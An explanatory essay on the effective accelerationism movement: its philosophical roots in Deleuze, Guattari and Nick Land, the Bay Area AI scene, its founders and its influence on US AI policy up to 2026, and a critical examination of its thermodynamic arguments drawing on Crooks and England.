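# Effective accelerationism and the social world of Bay Area AI developers

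## Accelerationism, the Bay Area AI scene and attitudes to risk

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters believe that market competition and new inventions will solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change, and that attempts to slow AI down do more harm than good. They oppose most AI regulation and call their opponents "doomers" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe) or "decels" (people who want to decelerate). Their main target is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning and that treats reducing the dangers of AI as a leading cause. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, notes that even the name e/acc is a dig at EA. It describes the quarrel as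 one about method, in which the safety camp wants to avoid risks before acting, while accelerationists think that people learn what a technology does only by building it.

Many accelerationists and members of the AI safety community live in or near San Francisco, where developers of the most capable AI systems often work, live and socialise with the people who fund those systems and the people who warn about them. Critics say this social environment shapes how developers think about danger. Accelerationists say much the same about the safety community, which they regard as a small, inward-looking group whose members frighten one another. Both criticisms concern how people form their beliefs, so it helps to know first what those beliefs are and where they came from.

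### The older accelerationism

The term "accelerationism" comes from a strand of European philosophy whose conclusions most e/acc supporters would reject. In 1972 the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus*, which grew out of the revolts of May 1968. They described capitalism as a force that breaks up settled arrangements, including customs about what food, sex or work are for. For example, a household that grows grain to eat has one use for it, but once the grain is for sale, anyone with money can put it to any use. Deleuze and Guattari called this loosening "deterritorialization". They thought capitalism also partly reversed it by turning whatever it had freed into a commodity. In a passage that later accelerationists often quoted, they asked whether revolutionaries should pull their countries out of the world market or push the market's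 tendency to break up settled arrangements further, and they leaned towards the second option.

Nick Land is a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In 1995 he and the "cyberfeminist" philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, dance music and the occult. *The no-human future*, an essay in Aeon magazine by the philosopher Vincent Lê (2026), traces how Land's view of capitalism changed. Around 1988 Land hoped for an insurrection against it. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism, through the machines it produces, would do more than any rebel to undermine humanity's belief in its own importance. Lê reads both positions as part of a single attack on human self-regard, for which Land came to see capitalism as a more effective means than revolt.

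Land's short 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* gives the mechanism in its plainest form. It starts from two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any drift from the set temperature. In positive feedback, each change produces more of the same change. Land thinks commerce and industry form a positive feedback circuit. Sales pay for machines, the machines make more goods to sell, and each round makes the next one larger. As the circuit tightens, it depends less on anyone's decisions, and mankind, he writes, is "its temporary host, not its master." Land concludes that the circuit has no purpose except to grow.

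Land regards capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence because markets already gather information and act on it without a central mind. He thinks it will in time produce machine minds far beyond ours and no longer need people. In a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), Lê writes that the prospect of a future with nothing human in it is, for Land, "something joyous".

Land also argues that a society that has begun to debate acceleration has probably begun too late, because deliberation takes months or years and acceleration shortens the period in which a decision still matters. Legislatures' attempts to regulate software make this argument appealing, but Land doesn't measure either period in the essay. His central claim also has a weakness, because real feedback loops run into limits such as scarce energy, saturated demand or hostile laws. Land dismisses these as mere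 delays to the real process. Deleuze and Guattari, whose model he was using, thought the tendencies that counteract capitalism's dissolving effects were as much a part of capitalism as those effects, and Land gives no reason to prefer his version to theirs.

Land uses the word "accelerationism" freely in the 2017 essay, but it came from an opponent, the British theorist Benjamin Noys. In a 2010 book, Noys applied it to thinkers who wanted to make capitalism more extreme on the principle that "the worse the better". Three years later Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the label for a left-wing programme to take over the technology that capitalism had created, especially automation, and use it to move past capitalism. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes this as the appropriation of a term that had been used critically.

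Land replied that left accelerationism cannot exist, because anything able to keep speeding society up is by its nature capital. This makes his claim true by definition. If a state planning agency sped up technology for decades, Land would have to count the agency as capital, so no possible history could prove him wrong. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) considers the movement largely finished, especially on the left. He defines it as an embrace of technology and abstract thought in order to break through to a postcapitalist future. By that definition e/acc would not qualify, since its supporters want more capitalism rather than an end to it.

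The word "accelerationism" also has a separate, violent sense. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) observes that since the late 2010s most people who encounter the word have done so in connection with white supremacists, who use it to mean committing acts of terror to sharpen social conflict until the existing order collapses. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the term in his manifesto, and in August 2024 the head of Australia's security agency listed "accelerationists" among the country's likely terrorist threats. These accelerationists want a white ethnostate, while e/acc supporters want faster computers and cheap energy, and nothing in the e/acc programme calls for violence. Land's philosophy also differs from the terrorists' doctrine, because he has no interest in preserving any human population, white or otherwise. However,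 after he moved to Shanghai he became a leading writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of the online right, and some of his later writing takes up racial themes.

Nick Land's name certainly circulates in e/acc, whatever the extent of his influence. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who became e/acc's best-known supporter, lists him as a "patron saint", according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. Andreessen's firm devoted part of a podcast episode to Land (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, *Monitoring the Situation #3*, 2025). VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a party in San Francisco at which the musician Grimes, the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin and a crowd of technology influencers honoured Land.

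All this is evidence of fashion, but it does not show that Land's arguments influenced anyone who builds AI. In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land said he had "no idea" how far his influence in the industry reached and was not in regular contact with anyone there. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land's vocabulary but declares that the machine "works for us", which is close to the opposite of what Land believes. E/acc is closer in temper to Extropianism, a Californian movement of the early 1990s that looked forward to a leap beyond the human through technology and free markets. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* calls the Warwick group a much darker British cousin of Extropianism.

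### Who is in the scene

The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are at the centre of the Bay Area AI scene. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco; Google DeepMind is run from London but has many staff in California. All three are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The labs also compete with one another, releasing new models every few months. Their public position is roughly that AGI should come soon and that careful companies should be the ones to build it.

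Most of the venture capitalists and start-up founders around the labs favour fast development and light regulation, partly from conviction and partly because a fund that has invested in young AI companies loses money if the law holds them back. One exception is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has spent years warning about AI and led Anthropic's first large funding round.

Most of the scene's alarm about AI comes from effective altruists and rationalists. The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning, and its members were discussing dangerous AI long before the subject was respectable. Two of the scene's common terms come from these circles. *Existential risk* means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024)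 define *alignment* as the degree to which an AI system does what people want it to do, and warn that "what we want" is itself in dispute. Many in both communities would like AI to slow down. The best-known request for delay, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and drew over 30,000 signatures. Others in the same communities took jobs at the labs because they believed that safety work has to happen where the models are.

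Progress studies is smaller and less heated. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed it in 2019 as the study of why some times and places advance faster than others. Its followers think rich countries have grown too timid about building things. This gives them much in common with e/acc, but they have no agreed position on AI, and some take existential risk seriously.

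E/acc itself is harder to classify because it is more a label than an organisation. Asparouhova points out that it became popular with many technologists who do not work on AI. On her account, they were reacting to years of public criticism of the technology industry, and e/acc gave them a way to be proud of their work again. If she is right, a person with "e/acc" in a profile may have no considered view about whether AGI is dangerous, so the number of such profiles is not a measure of how many people in the scene have weighed the risk and dismissed it.

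People often move between these groups or belong to more than one. People who left OpenAI, several of them over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and effective altruists were among its early backers. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, and launched a rival lab, xAI, that same year. Bristow and colleagues argue that any division into two camps is misleading. They were writing about the dispute between researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, and those who fear a future loss of control, but the point also applies to "accelerationist against doomer". They find that people disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how far anyone can steer a technology, among other questions. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers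 to the others.

### What someone believes, accepts and does

Talk of "attitudes to AI risk" conflates three things that can vary independently. A *risk estimate* is how likely a person thinks disaster is. *Risk tolerance* is how large a chance of disaster the person would accept to gain the benefits. *Conduct* is what the person does, such as taking a job, funding a company, resigning or lobbying for a law.

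In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent. He did not specify that he meant extinction, but the figure is startling from the head of a company that builds AI and has continued to build it. He may have an unusually high tolerance for risk, but a developer without one could act the same way. Suppose she thinks the chance of disaster is 25 per cent if her own careful company stays at the frontier and 30 per cent if it leaves the field to others (the numbers are invented). By her estimate, building lowers the risk, and she can build while believing that a sane world would accept neither figure. Whether her reasoning holds up depends on what her rivals would do without her. But an observer can infer very little about her tolerance for risk from her conduct.

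Most e/acc supporters consider the existential risk from AGI negligible, so they hardly need to decide how much risk to tolerate. Land thinks the risk is high and does not object to it. Two people can therefore support the same data centre even though one expects it to cure cancer and the other expects it to help end the human species.

People in the safety community often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues note that critics from several directions find the habit subjective and unscientific. They also point out that talk of existential risk is commercially useful to AI companies, because it makes the product sound powerful, which attracts recruits and investors. A number given on stage is therefore weaker evidence of private belief than it looks, though none of this shows that Amodei or anyone else is insincere.

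The distinction matters for the critics' charge because a social circle could affect any of the three. Friends who laugh at doomers might lower a person's estimate. Friends who all say "maybe 20 per cent" over dinner might leave the estimate alone but make 20 per cent feel ordinary. Someone whose housemates, savings and career are all tied to one company might keep both the estimate and the horror, and still not resign. A survey in which lab employees reported high estimates would be evidence against the first possibility but not the other two.

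## How effective accelerationism arose and what became of it

Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis traces effective accelerationism to late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live group audio feature, early in the Covid pandemic. A handful of engineers at large technology companies started meeting there to complain about work, using pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. They thought their companies had become timid and bureaucratic, and that the people who got ahead there wanted status more than they wanted to build anything. One of them posted as Based Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. He left his job after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and eventually took out a loan to start a company, buying $100,000 worth of processors for workstations in his home.

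### The founding texts

In May 2022 four pseudonymous Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that gave effective accelerationism (e/acc) its name. When Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter, some people were interested, some mocked it, and several asked what e/acc was. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a frequent critic of the technology industry, called its supporters "absolutely bonkers". Jezos later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post, and readers have had trouble ever since telling which parts of e/acc its founders mean seriously.

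On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They used ideas from thermodynamics, evolution and economics to argue for growth, free markets and an intelligence that need not stay biological. They described the text as a quick write-up of conversations they had already had, and ended by sending readers to "the original post by Swarthy". That name matches none of the four handles, though it may be another alias for one of them, so the authorship of the first text is less certain than that of the second. Marc Andreessen became involved in 2023 and was not a founder, although Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, says he launched the movement with Beff Jezos.

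Accounts of the movement credit its logo to Will DePue, an OpenAI employee. This is a direct but slight link between e/acc and the staff of a frontier lab, and it is not evidence of what DePue's colleagues thought.

### What the founders were reacting to

Beff Jezos said that a "mind virus" in big technology firms made engineers who worked on powerful technology hate themselves, because everyone around them told them they were bad. He wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. Asparouhova puts this complaint in historical context using the work of Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions, who found that steam, steel, cars and computers followed a similar course. Engineers developed the invention for years, investors invested heavily, a bubble burst, and society only then stopped to work out how to live with the result. The engineers were usually enthusiastic.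 With AI, some engineers were raising the alarm before the technology had done much visible harm, and e/acc's supporters found this strange and disheartening.

Asparouhova's account explains the movement's growth better than its origin. The May 2022 newsletter came six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the open letter that asked for a pause. At that point the founders could react against a stifling workplace, years of hostile press coverage, and an effective altruism movement at the height of its wealth. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed that November. ChatGPT then made AI risk a subject of public debate, and e/acc already offered a position for technologists who disliked the alarm.

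The founders were more careful about safety than their slogans suggest. Beff Jezos and bayeslord both said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called this work "reliability engineering" and asked followers to stop posting that e/acc opposed it, adding that he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". But more people heard the slogans than these statements of support. In a Twitter Space in March 2023, Grimes, who was friendly to the group, warned the founders that they were frightening people into lobbying for regulation.

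### 2023: investors, a boardroom and an unmasking

In *The Automation Race*, a New York Times column from December 2023, Roose recalls that he first thought e/acc was a fringe novelty among bored technology workers. A few months later, Andreessen was joining its audio discussions. He put "e/acc" in his profile, and in October 2023 he listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, also added the label. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied to a Beff Jezos post with the joke "you cannot out-accelerate me".

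On 6 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI held a developer event in San Francisco, hundreds of people filled a three-storey nightclub nearby for a party called "Keep AI Open". Grimes played a DJ set beneath a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Roose calls the event a coming-out party for the movement. The party's name referred to e/acc supporters' demand that companies publish their AI models for anyone to use and modify, which conflicted with OpenAI's practice of keeping its best models private.

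Eleven days later, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Two of those directors had ties to effective altruism, and much of the press presented the firing as a fight between altruists who wanted to slow AI development and accelerationists who did not. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written by the philosopher Émile Torres the following month, opens with this version of events. This account helped e/acc by presenting a group of pseudonymous posters as one of the two sides in a major technology story.

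It is doubtful that a dispute over safety and the pace of development explains Altman's firing. The board's public statement accused him of a lack of candour and did not mention safety or speed. A law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review, so its findings warrant some caution. Employees had valuable shares and a popular chief executive, which is enough to explain why they wanted him back without invoking e/acc.

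On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis for the magazine by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver matched recordings of Jezos and Verdon. Verdon had not agreed to be named, and many of his supporters called the article doxing, the exposure of a private person's identity online. Forbes replied that publication was in the public interest. The account had only about 67,000 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt, but its readers included some of the best-known investors in the country.

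Forbes's case for naming Verdon is stronger when it rests on the business interests that his name revealed. In 2022 he and Trevor McCourt had founded Extropic, a company that designs hardware for AI, and in December 2023 it announced that it had raised $14.1 million. An ordinary chip uses energy to hold each bit firmly at 0 or 1. Extropic's chips use bits that flicker between the two with a probability the designers can set, so the random motion that other engineers try to suppress does part of the calculation. Many AI methods depend on drawing random samples, and Verdon hopes to draw them with far less energy. Readers who heard Beff Jezos call for more AI and more computing could now see that he was in the business of selling hardware for both. That doesn't make his philosophy insincere, and he plainly cared about thermodynamics before anyone paid him to work on it.

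The unmasking did the movement little harm. Verdon began to appear under his own name. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he used an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman to defend billionaires as people who can plan over decades or centuries. That month Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told a defence conference that the "move fast and break things" attitude behind "effective acceleration" was too dangerous for AI.

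### Into politics

The first large legislative fight came in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their negligence led to a catastrophe. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill, as did Y Combinator, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Opponents argued that it would discourage open release because no developer could answer for what strangers did with an openly released model. Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support, and Elon Musk backed it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and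 cost without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced that they would support Donald Trump. Their reasons included a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains and the Biden administration's approach to cryptocurrency and AI. After Trump won, Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name when he commented on the result. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* points out that Trump had not campaigned on AI, though some of his allies had drawn up plans for "AI Manhattan Projects".

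Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (quoted in Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). In July the White House published an AI Action Plan. A coalition of legislators and technology investors hosted the launch with the All-In podcast (Fortune, 2025), whose presenters included David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy. Another Fortune report (2025) described the day as a "victory lap" for accelerationists.

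Sacks wanted federal rules to override state laws that burdened AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to industry influence, calls this the central idea of both the Action Plan and a national policy framework from March 2026. It also counts 12 executives or investors with significant AI holdings among the 13 members of the president's science council, which Sacks now co-chairs. In July 2025, Republicans in the Senate joined Democrats in voting 99 to 1 to strip one version of this override, a ban on state AI regulation, from a budget bill.

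Sacks also blamed effective altruists for public fear of AI. He argued that grants from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had paid for a propaganda campaign, and he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025). The figures do not support his argument, because the gap was about as wide a year before ChatGPT, when hardly any Americans had heard a warning about superhuman AI. A similar survey by the polling company Ipsos at the end of 2021 found 78 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States.

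### Election money

For the 2026 elections the industry set up its own political funds. The largest was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) with about $100 million. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Lonsdale had a personal link to e/acc, having interviewed Verdon on his podcast. The episode notes, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describe e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's technology allies were calling the safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

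The spending had some embarrassing results. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had been well behind the leaders, and Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* judged that the attack had helped his campaign. In May 2026 the fund's non-profit arm, Build American AI, was facing criticism over undisclosed advertising by influencers on TikTok and Instagram, which WIRED had exposed. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) condemned the practice.

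Democrats won the midterm elections in November, a defeat for Trump. The result is a poor measure of what the industry's spending achieved, because Leading the Future backed candidates from both parties. The fund's success rate would also be a poor measure, since a fund that can choose its candidates will tend to choose likely winners. The clearest effect such a fund can have is on politicians who see what happened to someone else and decide not to sponsor a bill, but election results don't show those decisions. The Bores episode suggests that some politicians may have drawn the opposite lesson.

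Trump's supporters were divided over AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Humans First, a group led by long-time Trump ally Amy Kremer, which published a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. The article raises the possibility that effective altruists started the campaign and were using her as its conservative face.

### The Pentagon's post about effective altruism

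In September 2026 the government attacked effective altruism by name. On 14 September, after Dario Amodei had spoken of a need to "pace" AI development and chip company shares had fallen, Trump denounced what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026). A day later, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures around Trump had made effective altruism a target. An account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, then posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist.

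The post is real, but accounts of its wording differ. Futrelle gives the caption as "Americanism, not effective altruism". Mathur dates the post to 16 September and quotes a different line, that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". One may be the text on the image and the other the message above it, or there may have been two posts. A screenshot published on 17 September with *Exclusive: Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) shows the handle @DoWCTO, which suggests that the account belongs to the office of the department's chief technology officer.

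The department's quarrel with Anthropic was a more immediate reason for the post than e/acc's old joke about effective altruism. In February Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with a statement, reproduced in the online post *Department of War*, that accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The September campaign continued that quarrel while the president was alarmed by falling share prices. Critics cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called the campaign a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

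### What e/acc caused and what investors wanted anyway

Most of these policies would probably have come about without e/acc. Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, as Mother Jones notes, so it already had a financial reason to oppose strict rules. Meta and Google opposed SB 1047 without using e/acc's arguments about thermodynamics. Roose observed in 2023 that e/acc's hostility to regulation was already standard among Silicon Valley libertarians. When Sacks and Vance argued against safety rules, they talked about competition with China and about big companies using regulation to crush smaller rivals. Both arguments have circulated in Washington for decades. The officials who made the policy came mostly from venture capital. The investor Jim O'Neill, an early sympathiser of e/acc, took a senior post in the administration in 2025, but at the health department.

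It is harder to measure what, if anything, e/acc added. It gave investors a cause that young engineers found funny and flattering, and it is easier to recruit people with "the builders are heroes" than with the prospect of a lower compliance bill. E/acc also made effective altruism its enemy in 2022, four years before the Pentagon did. This is weak evidence of influence, because by the time the Pentagon did so, many other people had given effective altruism a bad name, including Bankman-Fried, whose fraud conviction was front-page news, and the OpenAI directors who fired Altman. An official who had never heard of Beff Jezos could have come to oppose it too. The best evidence for a real effect would be a politician or investor who changed position after encountering these ideas. Andreessen is the obvious candidate, but he was already a well-known champion of technology and an opponent of regulation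 when he adopted the label.

### The dispute over its decline

By 2026, people who had followed e/acc online were describing it as finished. According to one widely discussed account, it peaked in the summer of 2024, and the label has since almost disappeared from Twitter and technology podcasts. In this account, the label faded because believing in AI no longer set anyone apart once everyone agreed that AI mattered, and by then the public associated AI with lost jobs and a flood of mediocre apps.

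Others reply that e/acc faded because it won. Its supporters wanted the technology industry to be free to build, the government largely granted this, and people tend to stop campaigning once they get what they asked for. A guest at the San Francisco party for Nick Land, which VICE attended, expressed the same feeling: "We've got power! The siege mentality is over!" He was talking about the dissident right in general, and a remark at a party proves little, but it shows how a group that defined itself by its enemies can lose its purpose once it thinks they are beaten.

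The two explanations are more compatible than their proponents suppose, since in both the label disappears while AI development continues. They differ on whether e/acc got its way, and the "it won" reading overstates its success. The administration adopted opposition to regulation, but investors already wanted that. Congress refused to block state laws, and California and New York passed safety laws. E/acc's most distinctive idea, a civilisation that spreads through the universe and may leave biology behind, is nobody's official policy. In October 2026, Mathur wrote that e/acc was back at the forefront of debate. His evidence was that Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had called for rapid growth in AI, but neither man needs the e/acc label to do that.

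Verdon is still developing chips at Extropic, and he recently debated Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who wants to speed up defensive technologies ahead of others. Verdon's politics have become more partisan. In the movement's early days he said that the conflict between acceleration and decline had replaced the one between left and right, and an informal Twitter poll found e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right. In November 2026, with the midterms approaching, he wrote that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

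## The argument from physics

In July 2022 Guillaume Verdon, still writing as Beff Jezos, and bayeslord offered what they called a "physics-first view" of effective accelerationism. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a list of short points with few links between them, but the argument comes down to four steps:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself so as to capture that energy and give it off as heat. Verdon and bayeslord take this idea, *dissipative adaptation*, from the physicist Jeremy England.
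2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are stages of this one process.
4. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Nick Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Verdon and bayeslord added the claim that thermodynamics supports the whole sequence. If they are right, people who want to slow AI down are working against something close to a law of nature.

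### Crooks's theorem

Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of atoms would look the same to us. Milk has far more ways of spreading through a cup of coffee than of staying in one spot, so it spreads. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of a closed system almost never falls. The law gives a direction of change, but until the 1990s physicists had few exact results for systems driven by an outside force, such as a gas under a moving piston.

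Gavin Crooks, then at Berkeley, supplied one in 1999 in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, with that gas as his example. Let the gas settle at the temperature of its surroundings, push the piston in at a fixed speed, and record the work this takes, W. The figure varies from run to run because the molecules hit the piston differently each time. Then do the reverse, starting with the compressed gas and drawing the piston out at the same speed. In the notation of *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007), a review of the field, lightly adapted, the two sets of results obey

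P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

P_F(W) is the probability that the compression takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the expansion returns the same amount. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two end states, which is the work an infinitely slow compression would take. T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. W − ΔF is therefore the wasted work, which ends up as heat in the surroundings.

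A compression that wastes 10 kT is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as an expansion that returns all the work. At room temperature kT is only about 4 × 10^-21 joules, so experimenters can observe such reversals in single molecules but not in engines. For a piston that wastes one joule, the exponent is over 10^20.

Chris Jarzynski had found a closely related equation two years earlier. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) points out that it lets an experimenter work out ΔF, a property of systems at rest, from many measurements of a fast, rough process. The *Notes* attribute dissipative adaptation to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which confuses these results with an older theorem about small disturbances near equilibrium. The naming error is minor. It matters much more that Crooks's formula compares a process with *its own reverse*, so it doesn't give the odds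 that the gas will be compressed rather than do something else.

### The entropy cost of making a copy

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied the same reasoning to a bacterium in a flask of broth. After twenty minutes there are two bacteria. The reverse process, in which one of the two turns back into broth, is possible in principle but fantastically unlikely, and a process so hard to reverse must produce a lot of entropy. The published version of the paper, from 2013, contains a general formula:

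Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs_tot is the total entropy produced per replication, in units of k. The growth rate g is how often each replicator copies itself, and the decay rate δ is how often each one reverts to its ingredients. If replicators copy themselves a million times as fast as they revert, each replication must produce at least ln(1,000,000) k, or about 13.8 k, of entropy. At a fixed temperature, this dissipates at least 13.8 kT of free energy, which is less than a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that the minimum falls to zero when the growth and decay rates are equal.

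One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years. England estimated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction actually releases about 10. DNA lasts around 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction can supply. This interesting result about the origin of life concerns the minimum heat a replicator must release.

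Even this result is disputed. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general method but argues that no real replicator can have both of the rates in the formula. A replicator forms much faster when an existing copy helps. In the exact reverse of this process, one copy helps another to fall apart, and since this takes two copies, it has no fixed rate per individual. A lone replicator could also revert to its ingredients without help, but if copies usually disappeared that way, they would also usually form without help, and the thing would not be a replicator.

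Real organisms avoid this by decaying into something other than their original ingredients, a separate process with its own physics. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Using that figure as δ, Kolchinsky calculates a minimum entropy production of 7.6 k per replication, whereas the bacterium actually produces about 3.3 × 10^11 k. England had put the same bacterium within a factor of three of its theoretical minimum because he estimated decay from the time every protein bond in the cell would take to break.

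Even if England's formula is correct, it does not support the claim that more dissipation is more probable. A defender of e/acc could rearrange it to read g ≤ δ × exp(Δs_tot), which allows a replicator that dissipates more to grow faster but does not make it do so. An idling car engine turns fuel into heat without making copies of itself. On Kolchinsky's figures, the ceiling on the growth rate of *E. coli* is higher than its death rate by a factor of e to the power of 330 billion, so this ceiling is not what keeps the bacteria from growing faster.

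### Where "exponentially favors" comes from

The better source for e/acc's claim is Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, who did compare rival outcomes. They took a collection of particles in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, with an outside force acting on it in some pattern over time, and asked which of two later states it was more likely to reach. They found that the odds depend on four things:

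- **Internal entropy.** A state that covers more arrangements of the particles is more likely.
- **Accessibility.** A state is more likely if the system could easily go back from it to the start. This sounds backwards, but a low barrier between two states makes travel easier in both directions.
- **Average dissipation.** A state is more likely if the system gives off more heat on the way there.
- **Fluctuation.** A state is less likely if that heat varies a lot from one route to another.

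The dissipation term does act exponentially. If the other three terms are equal, an outcome whose formation gives off 5 kT more heat is e^5, or about 150, times as likely. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three hollows. An outside force rhythmically raises and lowers the left-hand hollow and the barrier in front of it. The particle tends to hop left when the barrier is low, and each hop in this likelier direction gives off heat. It is a real discovery that matter can become "adapted" to a source of energy in this sense without life or natural selection.

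The argument's weak point is its condition that the other three terms are equal. In the toy model, the physicists adjusted the left-hand barrier so that the particle was equally likely to return from either side, but return probabilities are seldom equal in nature. In an example with invented probabilities, a system reaches outcome A half the time and reverses from it 1 time in 200. It reaches outcome B one time in a million and reverses from it one time in 10^15. If each outcome produces only the minimum entropy that these odds require, A produces k ln(100), or 4.6 k, and B produces k ln(10^9), or 20.7 k. B dissipates over four times as much as A but is half a million times less likely.

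Perunov and colleagues themselves warn that the likely paths are not those that maximise average dissipation alone. Much of the heat in a driven system comes from futile cycles, in which particles end up where they began.

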